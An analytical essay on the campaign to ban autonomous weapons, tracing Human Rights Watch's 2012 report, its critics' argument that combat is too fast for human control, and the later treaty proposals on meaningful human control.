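# Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and the argument that war is too fast for human control

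## The 2012 report and what it said about reaction time

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a further human decision. Since 2012, Human Rights Watch, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and a coalition now named Stop Killer Robots have argued that international law should keep people in control of the use of force. Many of their opponents reply that combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, and that an army that insists on human decisions will lose. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 the governments agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer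 robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The groups

Human Rights Watch is a New York organisation that investigates abuses around the world. Its arms division had a large part in the treaties against antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), and in the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers (1995), which became the groups' favourite precedent. The clinic at Harvard trains law students by having them do human rights work. Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both organisations, wrote *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots* with the clinic. The two organisations published the 50-page report on 19 November 2012.

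The campaign is slightly older than the report. Seven organisations founded it in New York on 19 October 2012, according to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* (2013): Human Rights Watch, Article 36, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of specialists who had been calling for international action since 2009. The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. Its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), demanded a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and introduced Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch as the first coordinator. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021. The coalition has since grown to more than 300 member organisations, according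 to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*.

### In, on and out of the loop

Docherty and her colleagues sorted robotic weapons by how much they leave for a person to do. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command, as with the Predator drones of the time. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article about the US Defense Department's use of AI, still cites the 2012 report for the meaning of "in the loop".

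The groups wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons," which they defined to include every weapon with the human out of the loop and those with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to matter. For example, an operator may not have enough time to override a computer's decision to fire, or a single operator may be unable to keep proper watch over a swarm of dozens of unmanned aircraft. The first example involves reaction-time pressure, because one decision must come within seconds, however many people are available. The second involves volume pressure, because there are more decisions than the available staff can examine properly. Hiring more operators would help only with the second. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, an analysis of drone warfare in Ukraine, describes both pressures at once, with safeguards that exist in name only after the number of targets and the tempo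 exceed what the operator can handle.

So speed was part of the definition from the start, and a government could not avoid the ban by seating someone in front of a stop button. But the definition does not specify how many seconds are enough or how many aircraft are too many. Docherty and her colleagues wrote that this would need further study.

The groups' public language was simpler and stricter. In Human Rights Watch's launch announcement (2013), Steve Goose, director of its arms division, said, "A human should always be 'in-the-loop'." Taken literally, that rules out every weapon with a human on the loop, even if the supervisor is competent and has plenty of time to intervene. CNAS's *Rage Against the Machines* (2012), a critique published two days after the report, had already described the proposed treaty as covering any weapon that a human oversees and can override. That was a misreading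 of the report, but an easy mistake to make.

### Why the groups wanted a ban

Nobody had built a fully autonomous weapon by 2012. Human Rights Watch (2012) cited military and robotics experts who expected one within 20 to 30 years, so the case for a ban was largely a prediction about what machines would be unable to do.

The report's argument begins with international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Docherty and her colleagues argued that both rules need human judgment. In many recent wars the fighters wear no uniform, so a soldier has to recognise them by their conduct and guess at their intentions. In their example, two children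 are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The soldier could understand the scene, but a machine might register two people with weapons and a third running towards it. They thought proportionality would be even harder to automate, because small changes in the facts can reverse the answer. Courts ask what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, and no programmer can write out every situation in advance.

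Docherty and her colleagues also cited the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899. Where no treaty rule covers a case, the clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". They said only that fully autonomous weapons *might* contravene it, and the clause is too broadly worded to support a much stronger claim.

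*Losing Humanity* also argued that robots would lack compassion. It granted that a robot feels no fear or rage, and that this has some value, since frightened and angry soldiers kill civilians. But soldiers can also pity the person they are aiming at, and troops may refuse an autocrat's order to fire on a crowd. A third concern was that leaders would find it easier to go to war if they could risk machines instead of their own troops, and that civilians would then suffer more of the harm.

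The last argument was about responsibility. If a robot kills unlawfully, the commander may not have ordered that attack, and the programmer and manufacturer may not have foreseen it. In its announcement of the report, Human Rights Watch called this an "accountability gap," in which there is nobody a court could fairly punish, so deterrence is weaker and victims get no justice.

Of these arguments, the one about judgment is the most vulnerable to progress in AI. The others would keep some of their force even against a machine that never mistook a toy for a rifle. The report raises speed separately from these arguments, as a reason to doubt that a supervisor could make up for what the machine lacks.

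### The timings

*Losing Humanity* cites weapons already in service as evidence on that point. Automatic defence systems shoot at incoming missiles, rockets and shells, and militaries bought them because people are too slow for the job. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, detects, tracks and fires at approaching missiles by itself. US forces used C-RAM, its land counterpart, against rockets and mortar rounds in Iraq and Afghanistan. The report takes its account of C-RAM from P. W. Singer, a scholar of military robotics. Singer writes that people contribute mainly through the initial programming, and that once the system is running, the operator can veto its actions but has only half a second to do so.

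The operator of Israel's Iron Dome, which launches interceptor missiles at rockets, has to make an almost instant decision. The German Mantis, a set of guns for protecting military bases, can fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away.

Singer's half-second is the time a person has to react, while the 4.5 seconds is the machine's response time. The latter gives only an upper limit on how long anyone could have to stop the first shot if the system fires as soon as it can. The only support for the half-second is Singer's statement, but the order of magnitude is hard to dispute. People need roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light flashes, so half a second is enough time for a reflex but not for checking anything.

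*Losing Humanity* also pointed to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Because of this bias, an operator with a veto may not use it even when there is time. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) gave two examples. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was on a steady course and broadcasting a civilian signal, but the ship's Aegis combat system displayed it with the icon of an F-14 fighter. According to Singer, none of the 18 sailors and officers on the command crew would challenge the computer. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries classified two allied aircraft as Iraqi rockets. The battery crews had a few seconds to decide, and they shot the aircraft down.

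When the Vincennes shot down the airliner, its Aegis system was in semi-automatic mode, the one with the least autonomy, and the crew authorised the shot. Human control failed as a safeguard, which supports the groups' suspicion of nominal supervision. But it also means that a rule requiring only a human command would not have saved the airliner.

Singer also cited research showing that operators performed on average 50 percent worse when they controlled two drones at a time than when they controlled one. The US Army was meanwhile planning for two people to supervise a team of ten ground robots, which would still need permission to fire. Singer quoted Thomas Adams, a retired Army colonel, who expected future weapons to be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct and thought armies probably could not avoid this. In the 2012 report, Docherty and her colleagues broadly agreed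 with Adams that fast weapons push people out of the decision, but they concluded that states should prohibit those weapons.

### Automatic and autonomous

The groups did not ask for a ban on Phalanx and Iron Dome because they distinguished automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine follows a fixed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm that paints cars. A ship's gun that fires at anything fast, small and heading straight for the ship also counts as automatic on this view. An autonomous machine works in open surroundings and adjusts its actions to what its sensors pick up, as a robot that hunts for fighters in a town would.

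Docherty and her colleagues accepted that the defence systems seem less dangerous to civilians, since they stay in one place and destroy munitions. But they called the systems "one step on the road to autonomy", doubted that the human veto was worth much, and noted that even a successful interception can drop shrapnel on a populated area. They recommended further study. The report used the systems to warn that human supervision is weak at machine speed, and that this would be far worse if the target were a person.

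The distinction is somewhat weak, because an operator with half a second to override C-RAM is much like the report's own example of someone who lacks the time to override a decision to fire. C-RAM falls outside the ban only because the report calls it "automatic". The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued two days after the report appeared, instead defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman listed Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome as existing examples of such weapons, and added that human operators switch them on and can override them.

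### The first critics

Anderson and Waxman (2012) were among the first to attack the report. On 26 November 2012, in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*, they argued that nobody could know what targeting technology could do a generation later, and that a treaty might forbid precise weapons that make fewer mistakes than people do. They also expected autonomy to increase in small steps, each slightly reducing the human role, with no identifiable moment at which a machine takes over. They preferred that the United States develop standards for its own weapons and persuade others to adopt them.

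Tom Malinowski replied for Human Rights Watch on 5 December in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*, which Anderson and Waxman (2012) published. He wrote that even if robots someday acquired something like a conscience, many countries would be able to field effective robots without one much sooner. He thought soldiers' ability to refuse orders was perhaps their most irreplaceable quality, because it limits what a dictator can do. He was also sure that militaries could tell a human decision from a machine's, even if the change from one to the other was gradual. This is the weakest part of his reply, because his own organisation had just described operators who hold a veto they cannot use. Anderson and Waxman answered that a treaty would do little to restrain the governments they worried about most. They pointed to Syria, where they thought the threat of American force, not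 the Chemical Weapons Convention, was holding Bashar al-Assad back.

Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal site Lawfare, objected more sharply. In *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*, Wittes (2012) argued that if machines could spare more civilians than people could, even in a few settings, a complete ban would lock in human error that technology could have removed. He suggested the example of an underwater weapon that hunts military submarines, where there are almost no civilian craft to confuse with the target. He also asked whether human supervision might merely slow Iron Dome down, making the people under the rockets less safe.

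Malinowski replied on 6 December, and Wittes (2012) published the reply with a rejoinder in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems*. Malinowski wrote that Human Rights Watch had never argued for banning systems that fire on unmanned objects such as incoming missiles, and that the debate was about attacks that kill people. Wittes welcomed this but said it would surprise readers of the report, whose recommendation covers fully autonomous weapons in general and whose section on defence systems shows clear concern about Iron Dome. He had a point, because Malinowski was exempting weapons by what they shoot at, while the report had distinguished them by how they work. The two tests can give different results, since a gun that follows a fixed routine might still fire at a crewed aircraft. The groups did not work out treaty rules for such systems until years later.

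Malinowski argued that, for weapons aimed at people, remote control already offers any benefit robots could bring to civilians. A remotely controlled machine can get close, watch for a long time and calculate the likely damage, while a person still decides whether to fire. To show what autonomy could add, Wittes imagined a small, quiet robot that hovers near a terrorist leader who lives among women and children, and strikes in the split second when the women and children are far enough away. He also proposed a missile that would crash harmlessly if, in flight, it calculated a higher risk to civilians than its operators had accepted.

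These are good examples of speed working in civilians' favour, but weaker examples of what the groups wanted to prohibit, because in both, people have already chosen the target. The hovering robot picks the moment to attack, and the missile can only call off an attack.

Malinowski conceded that full automation might bring a military advantage, because machines act faster when they don't have to wait for a human decision. He also warned that the United States would face enormous pressure to follow if its competitors deployed such weapons, and he saw this as a reason to ban them early. Neither he nor Wittes asked whether an army that kept humans in the loop could still beat one that did not.

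## The claim that combat is too fast for people, and the reply, 2013 to 2018

Within months, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, took up that question in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argued that an army that kept humans in the loop would lose the initiative to one that did not.

Most of their article is a legal answer to *Losing Humanity*. Schmitt and Thurnher thought the existing law of war would already rule out some autonomous weapons and limit the use of others, so they saw no need for a ban. But they also predicted that "operational realities" would push the United States to stop insisting on a human in the loop for lethal decisions. One was staffing, since by some estimates it took at least 55 people to operate a single Predator drone. Another was that an enemy can jam or hack the link a remotely controlled drone needs to fight. The last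 was speed, since China and other countries were developing weapons with autonomous features and future combat might therefore become too fast for human operators.

They explained the danger with the "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster than its enemy keeps the enemy reacting to events. Laid out in steps, the speed argument runs roughly like this:

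1. Rival states will field weapons that select and attack targets without waiting for a person.
2. Combat with those weapons will move faster than people can decide.
3. The side with the slower decision cycle loses the initiative, and probably the battle.
4. Requiring a human decision for each attack slows the cycle.
5. **So** a state that keeps the requirement will lose to a rival that drops it, and states will therefore drop it.

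Premise 4 is hard to deny, and some campaigners accepted it. Frank Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, granted that removing the delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response gives a tactical advantage. Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the campaign's founding members. Premise 2 was a forecast. Schmitt and Thurnher supported it by citing both the retired colonel whom Singer had quoted and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigned against these weapons and also expected robots to change the pace of battle dramatically.

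Premise 3 seems overstated. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote only that combat "may" become too fast, yet concluded that a force without fully autonomous weapons would "inevitably" fall behind. Firing is one part of the cycle, and an army that needs six hours to find the enemy gains little by saving five seconds when it fires. The premise is most plausible when the whole fight lasts seconds. A treaty might change whether premise 1 holds, which is why so much of the groups' reply is about rivals.

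### Reaction time and volume

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate reaction-time pressure. A rocket flies towards a base at 300 metres a second, and the base's radar detects it 3 kilometres away, 10 seconds before impact. The computer takes two seconds to confirm the rocket's path, and the gun has to open fire while the rocket is still a kilometre away, a little over three seconds before impact. That leaves an operator less than five seconds to decide whether to fire. Adding operators would not give them any more time, but a radar with twice the range would add ten seconds.

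Time pressure can also come from the number of targets. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, two scholars who oppose autonomous weapons, cite a rate of up to 80 targets an hour for people who approve the suggestions of targeting software. At that rate, one person working alone would have 45 seconds for each target. Ten people could spend seven and a half minutes on each, and so could one person if the commander cut the attacks to eight an hour. Unless the targets are about to disappear, the army sets the time limit when it decides how many attacks to make and how many people will check them.

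A salvo of rockets creates both pressures. More operators could divide the rockets among themselves, but each operator would still have less than five seconds.

Schmitt and Thurnher's point about staffing concerns volume, so it shows that human decisions may be expensive. Only reaction-time pressure can make them impossible, so the speed argument must rest on that pressure to show that people cannot keep control.

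### Automatic defence and the US directive

Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied in *Making the Case*, published in December 2016, the month of a CCW review conference. It rebuts 16 arguments against a ban, expanding on the 12 in Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014). The eighth of the 16 is that a ban would mean giving up military advantages, and the groups quoted Schmitt and Thurnher's prediction about tempo when discussing it.

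The groups replied that in many situations that require speed, such as missile defence, an automatic system following a fixed sequence could remove the threat as effectively as a fully autonomous one, and more predictably. This is a good answer for the rocket in the illustration, because hitting an object that is falling on a base at 300 metres a second does not require a machine that can tell fighters from civilians. The groups did not compare the systems' performance to support "as effectively", but their claim about predictability is plausible because a narrow rule is easier to test than a broad one.

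This answer does not cover every fast fight, however. Suppose an air force sends a drone to destroy mobile missile launchers, and the enemy jams the drone's link to its operators. The drone cannot find a launcher that has moved by following a fixed sequence, so it must either choose a target itself or come home. Two swarms of drones manoeuvring in response to each other are also about as far from a structured setting as combat gets. The groups said that a weapon cut off from its operators might make poor choices that nobody could override. That is a good reason to fear the weapon, but it does not give the air force another way to hit the launchers.

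US policy already treated missile defence as a special case. In the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense allowed weapons under human supervision to select and attack targets, except people, in order to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves defenders little time to react, and a saturation attack involves more threats than they can handle one by one. Senior officials had to approve lethal autonomous weapons outside this allowance before development and again before fielding.

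Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive a positive step and "in effect a moratorium". The groups now compared the directive's supervised defences with automatic defence systems and said they did not expect the ban to cover them, a point *Losing Humanity* had left for further study. They criticised the rest of the policy, which senior officials could waive and which would expire within ten years. The directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without saying what was appropriate. The groups asked whether one operator managing a dozen weapons would meet the standard, a question about volume pressure that the Pentagon had not answered.

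The US Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still allows supervised defence against time-critical or saturation attacks without senior review, provided the targets are "materiel", meaning equipment. It widens this exemption by allowing the weapon to be part of a network and to stand somewhere other than the base it protects. The Pentagon originally wrote the exemption to save people when there was no time to decide. A new clause extends it to supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks, so these weapons are exempt even when there is time to decide.

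In its review of the new version, Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the exception for local defence "may be legitimate". It objected that the directive still allowed weapons that target people, subject to a senior review that officials could waive in cases of "urgent military need". It also quoted a Pentagon spokesperson who had reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The main text of the critique unfortunately does not discuss the new clause about defending unmanned vehicles, where the argument that combat is too fast for people is weakest.

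### Escalation and the arms race

The groups next replied in *Making the Case* that speed is itself a danger. A fully autonomous weapon would make complicated choices in open surroundings, faster than anyone could intervene, and without understanding the political or humanitarian risks at the moment it fired. Fighting could then escalate out of control. If a swarm malfunctioned and attacked, the other side might respond in kind before either government knew what had happened.

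Sauer compared this to stock markets, where trading algorithms have reacted to one another in unforeseen and costly ways. Armies cannot test their weapons against the enemy's, so they cannot know how the two will interact. Sauer added that militaries have a selfish reason to worry, since a fast machine that mistakes its own side for the enemy can do great damage before anyone stops it.

Stop Killer Robots' *Military and killer robots* gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 refused to believe computer signals that American nuclear missiles were on their way. His doubt was valuable because the system was wrong. But he had minutes to think, so the case does not show what a person could have done with five seconds.

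The escalation argument gives both sides a reason to keep people in control, but it is less useful to a government whose rival has already stopped doing so. An escalatory spiral needs two machines that respond to each other, so a state that insisted on a human pause might still prevent one by acting alone, but it might also lose its ships during the pause. A government would have to weigh the risk of escalation against the risk of that loss, and *Making the Case* does not do so.

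The groups' last reply was that these weapons would start an arms race. If one state fielded them, others would follow to avoid falling behind. The technology would become cheap and spread, and the groups quoted a 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics experts warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". States in a hurry would field weapons they had not tested properly. The first state to field them would gain only a brief advantage, and every state would end up worse off for having paid for the race.

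This is plausible and compatible with the speed argument. Suppose each government ranks the possible outcomes this way, from best to worst: it alone has fast autonomous weapons, nobody has them, everybody has them, it alone lacks them. The groups argue that nobody having them is better than everybody having them, while Schmitt and Thurnher argue that being the only one without them is worst. Both can be true, in which case each government will want the weapons unless it can trust its rivals to go without them. This changes little if the advantage is "short lived", because a war can be short too.

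In their 2013 review of the US directive, the groups warned that American self-restraint might not last if other countries deployed the weapons first. In a talk in Moscow in September 2016, Stop Killer Robots (2016) said that governments' promises not to develop the weapons were unlikely to survive the thought that "if the other side acquires them then we had better do the same." Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, had said something similar that March. He promised that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except where things happen faster than people can react, such as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the Pentagon had not fully worked out what it would do then.

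The two camps largely agreed about how rivals would behave. The groups saw the rivalry as the reason for a treaty that bound everyone, while Schmitt and Thurnher saw it as a reason to keep the option of autonomous weapons open. The main question is whether such a treaty could hold. *Making the Case* relied partly on stigma, which the groups expected to influence even states that refused to join. Sauer supported a ban but was more cautious. Autonomy may be just a software setting, and it is hard to see how an inspector could tell whether a particular weapon was operating autonomously on a particular day. Sauer also pointed out that these weapons matter more to armies than blinding lasers did, which limits the value of the blinding laser ban, the groups' favourite precedent.

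### Deciding in advance

Another reply to the demand for human control is that people can decide earlier, even if nobody can decide in the last few seconds. The groups have more trouble answering this than the claim about losing battles. Schmitt and Thurnher noted that no weapon is entirely free of humans, since somebody programs its limits and somebody chooses to use it in a particular place. People would still make the judgments that the law requires, though perhaps earlier than usual. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Israel similarly told a CCW meeting in 2014 that human judgment already goes into the design, testing and deployment of weapons.

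If this is right, speed and human control need not conflict. In the rocket example, the officer who switches on the gun has already decided that it should fire at anything on that path at that speed. The groups accept this for automatic defence systems, so they cannot hold that a decision made in advance never counts as human control.

In both the 2014 paper and *Making the Case*, the groups replied that deciding to deploy a weapon differs from deciding to attack. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the conditions when the weapon strikes. A commander who launched a fully autonomous weapon would have to rely on the manufacturer's predictions of how it would behave in situations the manufacturer could not foresee. The 2014 paper added that launching a weapon calls for a different judgment from starting, changing or stopping an attack.

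The strength of this reply depends on how much can change after launch. An incoming rocket will still be a military target ten seconds later. But a drone that searches a town for armed men for two days may come across a wedding with celebratory gunfire, or men who are trying to surrender, and the commander's judgment on the first morning covered neither. Cases between these two differ by degree, and the distinction between deploying and attacking does not provide a cut-off. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, was undecided. In a statement that Sauer reproduces, it told the April 2016 meeting that control during development and deployment might not make up for having little or none when the weapon attacks.

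The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) later defended the earlier decision more fully, while attacking the idea that weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. In Schwarz and Renic's account of the argument, a person decides which kinds of people and objects the machine will attack, and the machine carries out that decision. Heller conceded that nobody can know in advance every target it will engage, but argued that this is not new. Heller cited the US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which waited on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Whoever laid the mine did not know which submarine that would be. Heller also cited "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into a place where the enemy may be hiding without knowing who is there.

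Schwarz and Renic argued in a 2025 symposium on Heller's article that CAPTOR is a poor comparison, because the weapons that worry critics would use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics and would act far more independently. They also argued that a soldier who carries out reconnaissance by fire, shooting without knowing who is there, still understands what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it.

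Their point about CAPTOR is persuasive, but if the problem is how broad the target description is, a decision made in advance may be good enough when the description is narrow and few civilians are nearby, as with a submarine in deep water. Their point about the soldier does not depend on speed or accuracy and would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Reconnaissance by fire was an odd practice for Heller to rely on, because soldiers kill civilians by shooting into places without knowing who is there. Heller closed the symposium with a reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

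### How long a person needs

Human Rights Watch and the clinic came closest to addressing how long people need to make decisions at the time of an attack in their April 2016 paper for CCW delegates, which is about "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 had introduced that phrase in 2013, and it gave the campaign a positive demand alongside the ban. The two groups wrote that people should control the selection of targets and the use of force in individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". They preferred "control" to the American term "judgment" because control is more likely to include the power to reverse a machine's decision. They also wanted people to be able to step in if someone hacked the weapon or it malfunctioned.

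That rules out a commander who approves a campaign and leaves each attack to the machines. It also implies that a person needs some time to decide, because nobody can reverse a decision after the missile has landed. But the main text of the paper sets no minimum time, so a government could not tell from it whether half a second was enough.

Other campaigners said more about what the time is for. Article 36 (2016) listed "timely human judgement and action" and the possibility of timely intervention among the elements of control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without being clearly aware of what is going on, does not have substantive control. Sauer thought that a person who gets no time for complex evaluation is no longer relevant to the decision.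 Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, warned that when software ranks targets, automation bias may lead operators to accept the one at the top of the list unless they have enough time and attention to deliberate.

None of them proposed a number of seconds, with good reason, since a single figure would be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others. Five seconds may be enough to call off a shot at an object that turns out to be a friendly aircraft with its transponder on, while five minutes may be too short to estimate how many people are asleep in an apartment block. But without a figure, each government can decide for itself what "timely" means, and the governments with the fastest weapons have the most reason to define it loosely.

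The 2016 paper contains a precedent for putting a number in a treaty, although the groups used it to show that the idea of control is old. Under a 1907 Hague convention, states may not lay unanchored contact mines at sea unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The hour limits how long a weapon may keep acting on a decision somebody has already made, rather than setting a minimum time for making one. This is close to the problem of the drone over the town.

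## From a ban to a treaty of prohibitions and duties, 2019 to 2022

In November 2019, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots adopted *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a proposal that the Harvard clinic had drafted. Until then the groups had mainly demanded a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The proposal kept a ban but added rules for weapons that states could go on using. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may act are central to the proposal.

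The treaty would place a general obligation on states to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It would prohibit some weapons outright. For all other weapons in its scope, states would have positive obligations, meaning duties to take specific steps to keep people in control.

The proposed treaty's scope is much wider than the ban's. It covers every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, including machines that the groups had earlier classed as merely automatic. Docherty (2020), in *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*, explained that states would then have to assess every such system, so that a dangerous one could not escape regulation.

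The general obligation is even broader because it concerns the use of force rather than a type of machine. It would apply to police as well as armies. According to Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), it would also cover algorithms that contribute to earlier steps in targeting, even if a person makes the final choice.

### What the treaty would ban

One prohibition covers systems that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The campaign's example was a system too complex for its users to understand, perhaps because it applies force based on machine learning or can change critical settings without human authorisation. In a 2021 guide for policy makers, Stop Killer Robots offered a more practical test. A system fails if nobody can limit where and for how long it operates, or if nobody can predict or understand what will make it fire.

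The other prohibition covers systems that select and engage people, even under meaningful human control. These systems would represent people by data such as weight, heat or sound, and the groups argued that killing people on that basis violates human dignity. Docherty added that this holds whether or not the people are combatants. In 2019 the campaign wrote only that the treaty "could" include this ban, but in Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) the groups demanded it.

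The ban on targeting people gave the campaign an argument that would still hold if the technology improved. Elvira Rosert, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, and Frank Sauer had pointed out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that objecting to these weapons because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers implies that they would become acceptable once they could. Rosert and Sauer wanted opponents to make dignity their main objection.

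### What makes control meaningful

The positive obligations depend on what a person needs in order to be in control. Docherty and her students drew three groups of components from earlier discussions among states and experts.

| Components | Concrete requirements |
|---|---|
| Decision-making | The operator understands the surroundings, knows how the weapon works and what it might identify as a target, and has sufficient time to deliberate. |
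| Technological | The weapon is predictable and reliable, sends the operator relevant information, and allows a person to intervene after activation. |
| Operational | There are limits on the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force, on how long the weapon operates, on the area, and on the types of target. |

"Sufficient time" still has no numerical definition. The campaign wrote that no component is enough by itself and that the components often work together, but it left open which of them a treaty should make compulsory. So tight limits on where, when and at what a weapon fires might compensate for having almost no time to deliberate. That flexibility allows some fast weapons, and it also lets a government argue that plenty of one component excuses the lack of another.

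In the frequently asked questions on *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (February 2020), Docherty answered the complaint that "meaningful human control" is too abstract. She wrote that law often relies on terms such as "effective control", and that court decisions, commentaries and government practice clarify their meaning over time. This is true, but it may not help a navy that has to decide this year whether a gun it wants to buy will be lawful.

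### Weapons already in service

The 2019 proposal does not name any existing weapon. Docherty discussed Iron Dome and Phalanx in her answers three months later. Both rely on sensor processing, so they fall within the proposed treaty's scope. But they "operate within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments", they target munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. She concluded that they seem to stay within meaningful human control and that the treaty "would be unlikely to restrict their use".

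The groups had already made this concession to the speed argument in 2013, when they said they did not expect a ban to cover such systems. But *Losing Humanity* had raised doubts about the human veto, which makes it awkward to call the systems meaningfully controlled. In the same set of answers, Docherty wrote that merely flipping a switch to turn a weapon on would not count as meaningful control. If half a second is too short for a useful veto and switching the weapon on is not enough, most of the control has to come from limits people set beforehand.

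### A ship's gun

Suppose a warship has a gun like Phalanx. The captain hears that an enemy has launched missiles and switches the gun on for twenty minutes. It fires only at fast objects that are heading for the ship and have come within two kilometres. The positive obligations apply here, but neither prohibition does, because the gun aims at munitions and the crew can predict what will make it fire.

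Before switching the gun on, the operator has to know what else is nearby, such as a friendly helicopter, and which speeds and courses the gun will treat as a threat. The operator must also be able to restrict the gun to certain directions, see what it is tracking and stop it. ICRC (2019), a working paper for the CCW, lists three requirements for supervising a machine in this way: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. Once a missile is close, the crew probably doesn't have enough time to intervene, even though it has a mechanism for doing so.

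The limits can still protect people, and they are a better safeguard than a last-moment veto. An airliner cruising ten kilometres up will never come within two kilometres of the gun, however distracted the operator is.

Twenty minutes in the open ocean is an easy case, though. In a narrow strait, a captain might want to keep the ship's gun on for weeks while helicopters and small planes pass close by, and the proposal sets no maximum time. It is also unclear how the ban on targeting people applies to aircraft with crews. The gun responds to speed and course, not body heat, so its target is arguably the aircraft, but shooting it down may kill the pilot.

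I have a bigger doubt about the gun's successor. If missiles begin to weave and release decoys, the navy may want to replace the fixed rule with software that has learned to recognise threats from examples. Docherty gave systems "that apply force based on machine learning" as an example of what is too complex to understand. On a strict reading, that would ban the new gun, even though it shoots at the same missiles over the same patch of sea. The test in the 2021 guide is more lenient, since the gun might pass if its crew could predict what would make it fire. That test seems better to me than a ban on a programming technique, but a treaty would have to specify which one applies.

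### A drone that hunts people

A loitering munition circles over an area and waits for targets to appear. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) gives the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, as an example. Suppose an army sends a similar drone over a town for two hours to attack anyone whose heat signature and outline match a man carrying a rifle. The ban on targeting people makes this drone unlawful, however fast or accurate it is and whatever its operator knows or can do.

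If states left that ban out of the treaty, the rules on control would still apply to the drone. The operator would have to know who is in the town and who might match the profile by mistake, such as a policeman or a boy with a toy gun. The operator would also need time to judge whether an attack was lawful, and a way to call it off if civilians arrived or the target surrendered. In a crowded town, these requirements would come close to requiring a person to approve each strike.

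An army would lose something by accepting this, especially when the enemy jams the link or when the army has more drones than people to watch them. The target's speed is usually not the problem. A person on foot covers about 80 metres in a minute, so an operator watching through the drone's camera will often have time to look properly.

It is also unclear exactly which weapons the ban covers. The army could change the profile from a man with a rifle to a motorcycle, and the drone would then be targeting an object, even though the army's aim was to kill the rider. Or an operator could pick out a man on the screen and let the drone follow him by itself for the last few seconds. Because the operator chose the target, the weapon may fall outside the treaty's scope altogether.

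Under the 2019 rules, the groups have a better answer about the drone that searches for mobile missile launchers after the enemy has jammed its link to its operator. The drone targets equipment, and the army could confine it to an empty stretch of desert for half an hour. It could not report to its operator or take new orders, but the proposal does not clearly require either.

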